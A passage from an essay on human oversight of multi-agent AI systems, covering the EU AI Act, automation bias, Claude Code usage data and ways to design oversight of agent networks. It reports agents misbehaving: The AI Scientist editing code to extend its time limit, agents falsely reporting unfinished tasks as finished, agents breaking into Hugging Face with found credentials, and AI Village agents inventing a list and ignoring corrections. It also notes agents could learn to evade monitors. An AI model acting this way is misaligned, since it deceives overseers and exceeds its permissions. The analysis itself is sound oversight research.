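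One inference in Tibebu and Shemtaga's proof does not follow. They argue that a member's information reveals little about the outcome, and infer that the member cannot consider the outcome very probable. But a gambler who knows nothing special about a roulette wheel with 37 numbers can still be 97% sure that the ball will not land on zero. Similarly, the buyer may have no idea what her software will buy too much of, but be almost certain that it will buy too much of something.

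The Foreseeability Bound is also doubtful. Suppose a man puts one bullet in a revolver with six chambers, spins the cylinder, points the gun at a sleeping stranger and pulls the trigger. The gun fires and kills her. He knew the chance of this was one in six, so under the bound he bears at most a sixth of the responsibility. Completeness requires someone to bear the rest, but nobody else was involved. The axioms therefore contradict each other in a case with no software and no cycle, although Tibebu and Shemtaga say that groups without mixed cycles do not have this problem. The man is plainly responsible for her death, because he knew about the risk and had no right to take it.

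### Is there a fixed amount of responsibility?

Under the Completeness axiom, responsibility is a fixed total, so a larger share for one person leaves less for everyone else. The philosopher Michael Zimmerman criticised this view in 1985. Suppose two nephews each put a fatal dose of poison in their uncle's tea, and neither knows about the other. Each nephew seems just as responsible for the death as he would have been if he had acted alone, rather than half as responsible.

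Philosophers disagree about how responsible each nephew would be if it took both doses to kill the uncle. Zimmerman thought that each would still be as responsible as if he had acted alone. Others think each would be less responsible because his dose was only part of the cause. Even if they are right, the reduction does not come from dividing a fixed amount of responsibility between the nephews. If the second dose had come from a contaminated teapot, the first nephew's dose would still have been only part of the cause, and nobody else would have been responsible for the rest.

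Compensation is different because it has a natural total. If the kitchen cost £20,000, the customer should get £20,000, however many people were at fault. Tibebu and Shemtaga support Completeness partly by appealing to joint and several liability, a rule that lets a victim recover her whole loss from any one of several defendants. But under this rule the chain, the supplier and the manufacturer could each be liable for the full £20,000, so their liabilities would add up to three times the loss, even though the customer can collect it only once.

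Letting the shares add up to more than 1 would not save the axioms, because the proof shows that they cannot even reach 1. The deeper problem is the assumption that people's degrees of responsibility must reach a particular total. In the cycle of four, the shares could add up to no more than 0.8. If the chain adds two equally autonomous programs to the cycle, the limit rises to 1.2 and the theorem no longer implies a gap. But nobody can foresee any more than before, and it is no easier to say who should answer for the fire.

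Tibebu and Shemtaga suggest that one could assign responsibility to coalitions and not only to individuals. They also accept that their impossibility result no longer holds if it is enough for the group as a whole to have caused the outcome. This is close to the view of List and Storrs-Fox, who think an organisation can be fully responsible for a disaster while each of its members is only slightly responsible. On their view, the members' shares need not add up to the organisation's.

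## Do human overseers of automated systems exercise judgement in practice?

The hardware chain can owe its customer a new kitchen whether or not anybody was supervising the software. Lawmakers usually want a human supervisor as well, because a good one might prevent the fire, while compensation only comes afterwards. This is the oversight claim, and it holds only if supervisors notice mistakes and act on them. How supervisors behave also matters to the constitutive claim, because the deliberating human in an automated network is often just the person who clicks "approve".

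### What the rules require

The best-known rule is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the text, lists what a provider must enable the system's overseers to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions
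- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output against other evidence
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop the system safely

A person can have all five abilities without using them. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, read the Article as requiring oversight that is effective while the system is in use, which a well-designed stop button does not guarantee. But *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that regulators still need clear standards for what counts as effective.

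*Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's duty about automation bias is especially hard to enforce, and criticises the Act for neglecting design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a provider could display a warning about automation bias above a large "approve all" button, and overseers would very likely still show the bias despite being aware of it.

The chain's purchasing network probably falls outside Article 14, because buying dehumidifiers is not a high-risk use. If the chain hired its shop assistants with three more agents, one to read applications, one to rank the applicants and one to write to them, Article 14 would apply because recruitment is a high-risk use, but its duties have not started yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the National Law Review reports that an amendment known as the AI Omnibus came into force six days earlier. According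 to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the duties will now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and on 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI inside products that already have their own safety laws.

Companies will also have to work out how the Article applies to several agents at once. Nannini and colleagues, writing before the Omnibus, note that the Act does not define "agent" and that the EU's AI Office had published no guidance on agents by early 2026. A draft international standard on human oversight assumes one bounded system that presents separate outputs to a reviewer. The chain's recruiter might see only the finished letters. She could stop a rejection, but would have no reason to unless she knew that the first agent had skipped the second page of the application.

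Article 14 does not require a person to approve every step. Nannini and colleagues explain that the kind of oversight needed depends on the risk that remains after the provider's other precautions. Reading the logs on Friday may be enough for reversible steps. It is less likely to be enough for a payment or an email to an outsider, where they think a person may have to confirm the step first.

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. According to Nannini and colleagues, its request for information covered governance controls, ways of identifying agents, and attacks such as hiding instructions in material an agent will read. A request for information only collects views, so it does not establish how closely a person should watch agents while they work.

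### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues (2024) proposed that an overseer needs four things to be effective: causal power over the system or its effects, the means to know what is going on, self-control, and intentions that fit her role. Networks of agents make all four harder to secure.

Speed is the main threat to the recruiter's causal power. If the third agent sends its letters within a second of receiving the ranking, she can stop the next batch but not the current one. Delegation also weakens her power, because pausing one agent doesn't take back what it has already passed on. If she switched off the agent that ranks applicants, branch managers might already be interviewing from its list.

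The main obstacle to epistemic access is volume. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, list what an overseer would have to follow: the agent's written reasoning, the tools it chooses, the inputs it gives them, its plans, and its messages to other components. An agent produces all this faster than a person can read it. In a group of agents, the crucial fact may be one that an agent failed to pass on, and an omission is hard to spot in a log no matter how long the overseer looks.

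Reading only the final result is a poor way to oversee an automated system. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) describe tests of The AI Scientist, a program the company Sakana AI built to do research by itself. When some experiments ran past their time limit, the program tried to change the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Somebody who read only the results would have seen a completed experiment. Passi and Singh explain such cases by saying that users delegate discretion to agents as well as action, because users say what they want and leave the agent to decide how to get it.

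They also did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory where scientists test coding agents on ordinary research tasks. The scientists run the agents under fixed conditions and examine the outputs, logs and failures afterwards, rather than watching them work. On closer review, some tasks that had looked complete turned out to rest on a shortcut or on misaligned data. The study covers one laboratory and gives no error rate that we could apply elsewhere. But the scientists were experts whose job was to find the agents' mistakes, so a recruiter with forty vacancies to fill is unlikely to do better.

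Self-control is the condition that reliable software makes hardest to meet. A recruiter will keep reading if she finds a mistake in every third letter, but after 600 good letters in a row she will probably start to skim, even if she intends not to. Passi and Singh therefore think that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one. The reliable agent may still be the better choice for the chain, since software that rarely errs could do less total harm even with nobody checking it.

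Even an alert overseer may have intentions that don't fit the role. The person who supervises an agent is often the person who wants its work finished. If the chain pays the recruiter a bonus for filling vacancies quickly, she has a reason not to look for mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that nobody who benefits from an agent's output should approve it, and that companies drop productivity targets that discourage scrutiny. That is easier for a large company than for someone using an agent on her own laptop.

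### The older evidence

In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called an irony of automation. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so she is least prepared when the machine fails and she has to take over. For example, a buyer who has not chosen stock for three years may no longer recognise that an order for 400 dehumidifiers is unusually large.

Later research established that people tend to accept even wrong suggestions from a machine. Mitchell and colleagues also cite evidence of anchoring, here meaning that people agree with an AI system's decision more often if they see it before forming their own. Explanations do not always help, because a fluent explanation may increase a reviewer's trust in a recommendation whether or not the explanation is correct.

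The legal scholar Ben Green applied such findings in a 2022 review of 41 policies that prescribed human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them. He also thought the policies did harm, because promising a human check made it easier for governments to justify using faulty algorithms.

This evidence comes mainly from systems that give one piece of advice at a time, such as a risk score for a defendant. It gives good reason to doubt that putting a person next to a machine is enough to ensure that the person exercises judgement. It is less informative about agents, because their supervisors have more to check but can also test an agent's work, or let it continue and step in later.

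### Experiments and arguments about agents

Mitchell and colleagues make the strongest recent case that supervising agents does not work as people hope. They argue that overseeing agents erodes the abilities it requires. Good supervision takes attention, critical judgement and knowledge of the task, and people keep these by using them. Someone who uses agents for months has fewer occasions to look for evidence, consider alternatives or do the work herself, so she gets worse at supervising over time unless her employer does something to prevent it.

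Their position paper reports no new experiment, so its argument depends on other people's studies. One found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. This does not establish the paper's conclusion, because writing an essay with a chatbot is a different task from supervising an agent, and a change in brain connectivity does not by itself show that anyone's judgement got worse.

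Evidence about people who supervise agents is more relevant. Dhanorkar and colleagues, cited by Mitchell and colleagues, found that experienced developers assumed that an agent's plan reliably showed what it would do, and that code was correct if it passed its tests. The developers also became distant from the code they had to review, so they had trouble fixing even simple problems. Other developers have complained in public that approving an agent's steps is mind-numbing. These reports make the slogan plausible, but people who write about being bored may not be typical, and none of this evidence compares the same supervisors before and after a year of supervising.

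Some of the shortcuts may also be sensible. A developer who trusts a thorough set of tests is relying on evidence, but she is exercising judgement only if she has considered what the tests don't cover.

One objection is that people may learn when to check an agent, as they learned not to believe everything a search engine found. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent asks her to authorise steps in a plan already under way, which demands much more of her. They add that agents are changing faster than people can get used to them. The reply shows that adapting will be harder this time, but only a study of the same users over a long period could establish whether people manage it.

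The argument also extends to training. Developers often use people's approval to judge which outputs were good. If tired overseers approve whatever is easy to skim, the next version of the agent may produce more confident and less detailed summaries, and overseers will then read even less. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a risk and do not claim to have observed it. They think developers could reduce the risk by checking approvals against an independent measure of how well people reviewed.

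### How people supervise a coding agent

The largest body of data on how people oversee agents comes from Anthropic, a company that sells them. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions, many of them with Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and editing software. By default, Claude Code asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file. Users can instead let it act without asking, and they can interrupt it at any time.

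| | Newer users | More experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

A turn, the period from when the agent starts work until it stops, usually lasts about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than about 25 minutes in the autumn of 2025 and more than 45 minutes by early January 2026.

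So experienced users use automatic approval more and also interrupt more. These data are observational, so experience may not be the cause. The automatic-approval figures, which Anthropic published on 18 February 2026, cover users who had signed up after 19 September 2025. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day, and people who use a coding agent that much may have been more trusting, or more skilled, from the start. Anthropic also mentions that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, and that new users approve each step partly because of the default settings.

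Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission requests, but gives no sample or period for this figure. It also says that users who repeatedly click "approve" stop paying close attention, which it calls approval fatigue. That may well be true, but the 93% figure does not prove it, because most of the requests may have deserved approval.

Anthropic also looked at agents that other companies had built on its models, and found that people were less often involved in complex tasks. For the simplest tasks, such as editing one line of code, 87% of the agents' uses of tools had some human involvement, compared with 67% for complex tasks, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are probably too high, because Anthropic had its model Claude do the classifying, and manual checks found that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none,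 since a conversation may contain a person's words without that person steering the agent.

Overall, 73% of these tool uses appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, which is a broader category than requiring a human's approval before a step can happen. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. If that estimate is right, a mistake that the overseer missed could usually be corrected later, as long as somebody noticed it.

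### Fewer approvals, better attention

Anthropic's own interpretation is that experienced users still supervise, but in a different way. In its view, effective oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, and requiring people to approve every action would slow them down without necessarily making anything safer. Similarly, a driving instructor watches the road and keeps a foot near the second brake rather than approving each turn of the wheel. She would probably teach worse, and less safely, if the learner had to ask permission to change gear.

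The company has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the rise in interruptions is evidence for it. An interruption is a better sign that a person is paying attention than an approval is. When the agent has stopped and is waiting, clicking "approve" is the easiest way to get on with the job, so a bored user will do it as readily as a careful one. Doing nothing is easiest while the agent is running, so a user who interrupts has usually noticed something.

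Only some interruptions are cases of catching an error, however. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by their likely reason. In 32%, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 19%, the user had received enough help, wanted to take the next step herself, or had changed her mind about what she wanted. These are all reasonable grounds for interrupting, and most of them show that the user was following the work.

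The rise is also small. The news site The Decoder observed that even experienced users intervene less than 10% of the time. In the remaining turns, they might have been watching closely and found nothing to correct, or they might not have been paying attention. Counts of interruptions cannot distinguish these possibilities, because they do not include how many mistakes the agent made or how many of them the users let pass.

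Figures from inside the company have the same limitation. Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic's employees fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Less intervention evidently did not ruin the results, but a better model would produce both changes even if the employees had stopped paying attention.

It is also unclear how far this applies beyond software. Anthropic points out that people can test code, compare versions and review the work before releasing it. The chain's recruiter cannot test whether a rejected applicant would have been good at the job. To check a rejection, she would have to read the application herself, which is the work she delegated.

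The agent directs part of the user's attention by asking questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. This could be efficient, since a person who cannot read everything may do well to focus on the difficult cases that the agent raises. But it works only to the extent that the agent can detect when it is uncertain. An agent that is confidently wrong about a batch of applications will not ask about them, and Anthropic accepts that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

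### Judgement exercised beforehand

A person may also have done her thinking before the agent started. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) imagine the head of a research group whose agent handles dozens of items of her correspondence an hour. She might as well write the replies herself if she had to approve each one, but if she looked only at monthly totals, she could miss harm until it was done. For example, the agent might decline a student's meeting requests one at a time, each for a good reason, until the student had no supervision.

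Baum and colleagues propose that a teacher using an automated agent set out beforehand the rules, values and priorities it should follow, and when it must refer a matter to her. If she later reads the record and finds that the agent has treated students' requests as routine, she changes the instructions. She can also intervene while the agent is working, on the terms she has set. Baum and colleagues regard this as a way to meet the tracking condition for meaningful human control, especially when the reasons to be tracked are long-term, such as her commitment to her students.

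An employee would probably have understood that commitment without being told. A manager can ask a new assistant whether he sees why students matter, and correct him if he doesn't. Baum and colleagues think we cannot rely on such a conversation to change how an agent behaves, so the head of the group has to spell out much that she would normally leave unsaid.

This is a philosophical proposal, not a finding about what people do. People could set terms as thoughtlessly as they approve payments, and Baum and colleagues warn that someone might write instructions and keep logs without really overseeing anything. They also leave cases involving several agents for later work. For example, if the correspondence agent passed the students' requests to a scheduling agent, it would also have to pass on the professor's priorities intact.

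Still, the proposal identifies a kind of judgement that counting approvals doesn't measure. The head of the group may never see the message that offers a student an appointment on Tuesday, but the student gets the appointment because the head thought about what she owed her students. The hardware chain's director, who signed a form and thought no more about it, has a much weaker claim to have exercised judgement over the dehumidifiers.

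### What a recorded approval shows

Suppose the chain's clerk receives 1,000 payment requests, 70 of which are mistakes. If he refuses exactly those 70, he approves 93% and has done his job perfectly. If he refuses 70 at random, he also approves 93%, but on average he catches only about five of the mistakes. His approval rate, whether high or low, is therefore poor evidence of how careful he was.

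The record of a single approval establishes even less. It shows that someone using the clerk's account clicked the button. If the system could not pay without that click, the click was also a necessary cause of the payment. The record does not show that the clerk read the invoice, understood it or could have refused it without getting into trouble.

A company can get better evidence than this. Among other measures, Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the reviewer finds them. If the chain planted 20 bad invoices and the clerk caught 18, he was evidently not clicking at random, since someone who refused 7% at random would catch one or two. The chain could also check whether he spends longer on complicated orders than on simple ones, and whether he asks for more information when a lot of money is at stake. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge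 that this is workplace surveillance, and that a measure tends to lose its value once people aim for it. For example, a clerk who knows that the chain is timing him can leave each invoice open without reading it.

Even a clerk who catches 18 planted errors might not have deliberated about any of them, since an experienced buyer can see at a glance that 400 pallets is wrong. For Davidson it would be enough that she could justify her refusal, which we can check by asking her why she refused. Asking why she approved an order is also useful, especially if she had to write down her own figure before seeing the agent's. If she wrote 40 and then approved 400, she may have learned something from the forecast or just given in, and her answer might indicate which.

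None of this would satisfy someone who holds that a network acts only when a person deliberates about what it does. She would need to know whether the clerk deliberated about each payment, but the log has the same entry for the invoice he thought hard about as for the 39 he approved without scrutiny.

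## Where in a network of agents should people decide?

A clerk who approves payments one at a time affects what a network does at only one point. Someone else may have set the spending limits, and a third person may be able to switch everything off. Suppose the hardware chain gives each of its 200 shops an agent that orders stock, books deliveries and changes prices. People could make decisions about these agents at five points.

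| Where the person decides | What she must know | What she can prevent | What she misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beforehand, by setting goals and permissions | What the agents could do, and which outcomes matter | Whole kinds of action, such as buying recalled goods | Dangers that nobody thought of |
| During the work, by approving selected actions | The facts of each case, including any the agent left out | A bad action before it happens | Actions that nobody selected, and harmful combinations |
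| During the work, by watching the group | What is normal for the group as a whole | Harm that builds up across many agents | A single bad action that hardly changes the totals |
| When something goes wrong, by stopping or reversing it | That something is wrong, and what a stop would disrupt | Further harm | Harm that nobody can undo |
| Afterwards, by reviewing the record | Which agents did what, and why | A repetition | The first occurrence |

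### Deciding before the agents start

Once the director makes a rule, it applies to every later action, so he has no more to write for 200 agents than for three. But he has to foresee each danger.

Baum and colleagues, who proposed anticipatory oversight, call the terms that a person sets beforehand a normative agenda. It has four kinds of content, and the chain's agenda might include these:

- Purposes: keep the shelves full, but put customers' safety first if the two conflict.
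- Authorisation boundaries: buy only from approved suppliers and spend no more than £5,000 a day.
- Considerations: the chain owes some loyalty to a supplier who helped it through a bad winter.
- Escalation triggers: ask a person before ordering a product that the chain has never sold.

The considerations are the hardest to turn into software because one can outweigh another. Loyalty is a reason to order from the old supplier, but a much weaker one if his heaters have started to catch fire. Baum and colleagues therefore think an agent needs reasons it can weigh in new cases, and that a closed list of rules would leave out how the reasons affect each other.

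They expect the first agenda to be incomplete. In one of their examples, an agent that handles a professor's correspondence forwards an unpublished manuscript several times, always to someone with a plausible claim to see it. When the professor looks at the forwards together, she realises that she wants stricter confidentiality than she had written down, and she revises the agenda.

Baum and colleagues leave open whether current systems can support such an agenda. The software would have to preserve the structure of the person's reasons, keep records that she can check against those reasons, and act promptly on her revisions. If a high-risk system needs anticipatory oversight and the software can't support it, they think people should delay using the system. They also cite a study in which Shapira and colleagues tried to make live agents misbehave and found that some reported finishing tasks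 they had not finished. A professor who checked only such reports would revise her agenda based on false information.

Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, suggest a rule of "justified delegation", under which people widen an agent's powers only where there is evidence that its authority has limits, that they can trace its actions, that they will detect its failures and recover from them safely, and that human control suits the task. The chain could start each agent on £500 a day and raise the limit once staff had shown that they could find and cancel its bad orders. Zhu and Cai call the rule a heuristic, not a law or a certified score. It is sensible, but evidence from small orders may not carry over to large ones, since a supplier who lets the chain cancel one heater may refuse to take back 400.

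### Authority should shrink as agents pass it on

The director can set a limit for an agent, but that agent may hand work to other agents he has never heard of. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's industry department, recommends narrowing the authority each time work is handed on. A shop's agent with £5,000 to spend might give a negotiating agent £2,000 to buy dehumidifiers by Friday, and the negotiating agent might give a transport agent £150 to book one lorry. The transport agent cannot buy dehumidifiers, and neither of the others can give it permission to do something they could not do themselves.

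An agent can get round its own limits by asking another agent to act for it. Computer scientists call this the confused deputy problem. For example, a forecasting agent with no power to pay may send a request to the paying agent, which treats the request as already approved. Reid and colleagues think language models are especially prone to this because developers do not generally train them to question the authority of whoever instructs them. The paying agent should therefore check what the director authorised rather than accept another agent's message as proof.

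An agent also has to check its authority at the right time. In an example from the report, a company mistakenly authorises its agent to spend $20,000 on servers, then lowers the limit to $10,000 while the agent is still negotiating. The agent checks its authority only on the first day, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. Another check just before the purchase would have prevented this.

Narrowing each permission separately is still not enough when the permission is for money. An agent with £5,000 could give five assistants £4,000 each, so that each has less than it does but together they can spend £20,000. The amounts have to come out of the same budget:

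amount kept + all amounts passed on ≤ amount received

These limits work only if the payment system or the bank enforces them. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had no permission to enter, but one of them found working login details. Agents can also still make bad decisions within the limits. Two common technical standards, Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, make it easier for agents to use tools and exchange tasks. Zhu and Cai point out that a shared standard lets one agent understand another's request but does not show that the request deserves trust.

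### Approving 1,200 actions an hour

Suppose each of the 200 agents proposes six actions an hour that could have serious consequences. If a person spends one minute on each, reviewing all 1,200 actions every hour takes 20 people working without breaks.

The chain could instead have software select 2% of the actions for a person to review. That is 24 actions, which take her 24 minutes an hour. Suppose the selection includes 90% of the harmful actions, and she catches 70% of the harmful ones she sees. The share of harmful actions she stops is

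0.90 × 0.70 = 0.63, or 63%

Full review is therefore better only if the 20 hurried reviewers catch more than 63% of the harmful actions. If they catch half, full review requires fifty times as much reviewing and stops less harm.

If full reviewers also catch 70% of the harmful actions they see, and 12 of the 1,200 actions each hour are harmful, full review stops an average of 8.4 an hour and selective review stops about 7.6. Whether the difference is worth more than 19 extra salaries depends on whether a typical harmful action wastes £40 or burns down a kitchen. Full reviewers would probably catch a smaller share than selective reviewers, because people tend to skim after a long run of good cases. Only one in a hundred of the actions in full review is harmful, compared with almost half of the 24 that the software selects.

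Selective review works worst when many agents go wrong at once. The reviewer can see only 24 actions an hour, so the selection cannot include 90% of the harmful ones if there are more than about 27 an hour. Suppose a faulty update makes 120 actions an hour harmful. Even if the software sends her only harmful actions, she sees 24 and stops about 17, or 14% of the total. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum load for each reviewer, and slowing or pausing less important agents when the queue exceeds it. This would help with the faulty update, provided the software sent the extra cases to the queue.

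It would also be hard to check whether the figure was really 90%. If 12 actions an hour are harmful, the software misses an average of 1.2 of them, among 1,176 actions that nobody reviews. A person who checked another 12 of these at random every hour would find a harmful one about once in 80 hours. Planting known errors would test the figure faster, but only for the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant.

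Reid and colleagues suggest sending people the actions that are irreversible, unfamiliar or high-impact, that affect outsiders, or that the system has low confidence about. Ordinary reversible actions can go through under automatic rules. They also suggest keeping some decisions for people even when the software could make them, so that the reviewers keep their skills.

### Two hundred lorries

Now suppose the chain advertises a sale that starts at nine on Monday, and each of the 200 agents books a lorry to collect stock from the central warehouse at eight that morning. Each booking is within budget and sensible for its shop, but all 200 lorries arrive together and the queue blocks the main road.

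If the software treats these bookings like any other actions, four of them reach a person under selective review. Under full review, each of the 20 reviewers sees about ten. Even a reviewer who catches every harmful action has no reason to refuse a booking, because no single booking is harmful. A reviewer might notice that all of hers are for eight o'clock and ask about the rest, but she would then be monitoring the group rather than reviewing single actions.

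Watching the group means tracking what no single agent's record shows, such as total bookings per hour or how many agents change supplier on the same day. Reid and colleagues also suggest mapping which agents influence which. Someone with an hourly chart of deliveries would have noticed the lorries on Friday without reading any bookings.

There is empirical evidence that harm can arise this way. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Assad and colleagues of German petrol stations that adopted pricing software. In markets with two or three sellers, profit margins rose by roughly 36%, although the programs had no explicit way to communicate. Someone looking at one price change would have seen only a program responding to its competitors. These programs were not language models, so the study doesn't show how common the problem will be among today's agents.

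People could also monitor the files that agents share. The AI Village is a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a group chat. In 2025, one of its agents invented a list of 93 contacts. When it asked another agent to look the list up, that agent created an empty file with the list's name, and the others took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for it, though people repeatedly told them there was no such list, so telling a group of agents that it is wrong may not be enough to stop it. Someone monitoring changes to the shared files might have noticed that this one had no source.

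It would be better to find such problems before the agents start work. Reid and colleagues recommend testing the whole network, not only its members. The chain could begin with a few agents in a simulated warehouse, add more, and see what happens when one sends false information or stops responding. This takes a lot of work, since the number of possible situations grows very quickly with the number of agents. The tests could also miss problems, since a simulation with 20 lorries might never produce a queue.

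If developers train agents to avoid whatever a monitor reports, the agents may learn to do the same things in ways the monitor cannot detect.

### Stopping and reversing

At 1,200 actions an hour, the agents will take another 100 actions if a manager needs five minutes to notice a problem and reach the stop button. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend circuit breakers, which pause trading or spending automatically when some total passes a threshold. The chain's system could stop accepting bookings for any hour that already has 12 lorries. A person would still decide, by setting that limit in advance.

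A shutdown also has to reach every agent. If one agent has started three others, switching it off may leave them running unsupervised. Reid and colleagues suggest that each agent pass a shutdown signal on to the agents it started, and that every agent have an expiry time in case the signal fails.

Stopping the agents can sometimes cause harm. If they are halfway through replacing a dangerous heater with a safer model, a sudden stop could leave the dangerous ones on the shelves. The person with the stop button needs to know this, and needs permission to press the button without first finding her manager.

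An action is easiest to reverse before it involves anyone outside the company. The chain can cancel a transfer of stock between two of its shops, but once a supplier has loaded a lorry, the chain needs the supplier's cooperation to cancel the order. If the system holds every order for ten minutes before sending it, the manager who takes five minutes to react can still cancel the orders placed in that time. But ten minutes may be a long wait for a shop that needs a pump because its roof is leaking.

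### Agents that demand explanations

Whoever reviews the lorries on Tuesday will want to know which agent was at fault. Reid and colleagues give three reasons why the reviewer may not find out. The records may be incomplete, or they may be complete but too complicated for anyone to find the decisive step. There may also be no decisive step, because the harm came from many reasonable actions, as it did here. In that case, the reviewer can still change the booking rules, even though there is no single agent to correct.

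In *Designing for Accountable Agents*, Cranefield and Oren (2026) propose that agents do some of this work themselves. They ask what an agent would need to give accounts of its own conduct and demand them from others, whether people or programs. Most research on accountable AI is instead about how people can hold a system to account.

They borrow a three-phase process from research on public administration. The agent first reports what it did. The party that asked for the account then questions the agent, which defends or explains its choice. Finally, that party reaches a judgement, which may lead to a sanction. In the chain, a transport agent might ask the shops' agents why they all want deliveries at eight o'clock. They explain that the sale starts at nine, and the transport agent points out that most shops have enough stock to last until noon. It then sends them a staggered timetable.

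This outcome is not a punishment, and Cranefield and Oren list several other remedies from research on public services, including correcting the error, compensating whoever suffered, and changing procedures to keep it from happening again. They think accountability could help networks of agents mainly by controlling what agents do and by sharing what one agent learns with the others.

The part about control is less convincing. Cranefield and Oren expect a rational agent to put more effort into goals it must answer for, because it wants to avoid sanctions. But Reid and colleagues point out that dismissal and liability do not deter software agents, which may exist only for a single task. A developer could design an agent to avoid sanctions, but the threat of losing its job may have no effect on an ordinary language model. The benefits of learning do not depend on fear of sanctions, since the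 staggered timetable works even if the agents are indifferent to having caused the queue.

An agent may also fail to notice that another agent's account of its reasons is false, because the two may have the same blind spots. Reid and colleagues cite Kim and colleagues, who compared more than 350 language models and found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. A person, or at least a quite different program, should therefore check some of the explanations that agents have accepted.

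Cranefield and Oren say they are offering a research agenda, not complete solutions. They also mention March and Olsen's finding that people who may have to account for themselves become more cautious about change and take fewer risks. Cranefield and Oren think rational agents would avoid this unless their designers had built human biases into them. Language models learn from what people write, so they may well have these biases already.

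### When the agents belong to different companies

So far the chain has controlled every agent, so it could use all five placements. Reid and colleagues compare this with two other arrangements. In one, several companies run their own agents under agreed rules. In the other, agents meet strangers on the open internet with no common authority.

If the lorries belong to a haulier with its own booking agents, neither company can see everything, because the chain knows what its shops asked for and the haulier knows what it promised to its other customers. They have to share data to watch the total. They could also agree on what "delivery" and "deadline" mean, test their agents together, and allow a short period in which either side can cancel. For reviews, each company can sign the record of what its own agents did. The signature prevents the company from later producing a different record, but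 does not prove that the signed one is true.

Two rivals may be reluctant to share such data. The petrol stations profited from their higher margins, so they had little reason to report the pattern. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend that operators of shared marketplaces monitor prices across all their sellers and make reporting a condition of taking part.

On the open internet, the chain can restrict its own agents, treat every stranger as a possible cheat, and still require a person's approval for large purchases, but it cannot switch off a stranger's agent or see the whole group of agents. The number of agents may also mislead it, because one person can run many. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers found only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents, so a seller with a thousand good reviews may have written them all. Reid and colleagues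 say the infrastructure for monitoring such groups does not yet exist. No single operator can halt a failure that spreads across many platforms, and it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it tried.

A company may also be in this position without knowing it. The chain might build a chat service for human customers and find that many of them have sent their own agents instead.

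Reid and colleagues offer a selection of controls without prescribing any. Human organisations have long used some of them, such as limited permissions. There is much less experience with the rest, because the companies Reid and colleagues consulted in 2026 rarely had agents designed to coordinate with each other.

### What the theories of agency change

People can agree to install a stop button without settling whether the network acts. A Kantian might want one because she doubts that the agents can weigh reasons. List and Pettit could want one because a group agent may have bad goals, and an actor-network theorist because the button would make a difference to what happens. An engineer who thinks the network is only a complicated machine would want one too, as she would on a lathe.

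They are more likely to disagree about what to monitor. Someone who thinks that only individuals act for reasons will begin with each agent's instructions, information and explanations. Someone who follows List and Pettit will look at the procedure that combines the agents' judgements. The three software checkers could together release a change that all of them opposed, and no single checker's record would contain a decision to release it. A relational theorist would add the shared files and the budget, and Soltanzadeh, who describes six channels of impact, would also look at whoever designed and regulated the system.

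People can watch a group without thinking that it is an agent, however, as traffic engineers do when they count cars. The theories matter more for predicting what happens after somebody intervenes. Suppose the chain limits bookings to 12 lorries an hour. If the 200 agents were only reacting to the same advertisement, the limit will probably end the problem. But if they form a group agent whose goal is full shelves by nine, it may look for another way to fill them.

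Separate agents might also look for another way, for example by each hiring a van, so seeing many vans would be weak evidence of a common goal. If agents for well-stocked shops gave up their early places to shops with empty shelves, that would be better evidence. A manager who saw this should expect the group to adapt to her next rule too. She also shouldn't rely on stopping a few leading agents, since after the main coordinators of the attack on Hugging Face stopped, a different agent was soon coordinating some of the remaining agents.

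The constitutive claim has the least effect on the design. Someone who accepts it could say that the network acts when the director sets its goals in enough detail to direct it, but not when he is merely ready to stop it. That might be a reason to prefer the first arrangement if he wants the bookings to count as actions, but he can't use the claim to work out which arrangement is more likely to keep 200 lorries off the main road.
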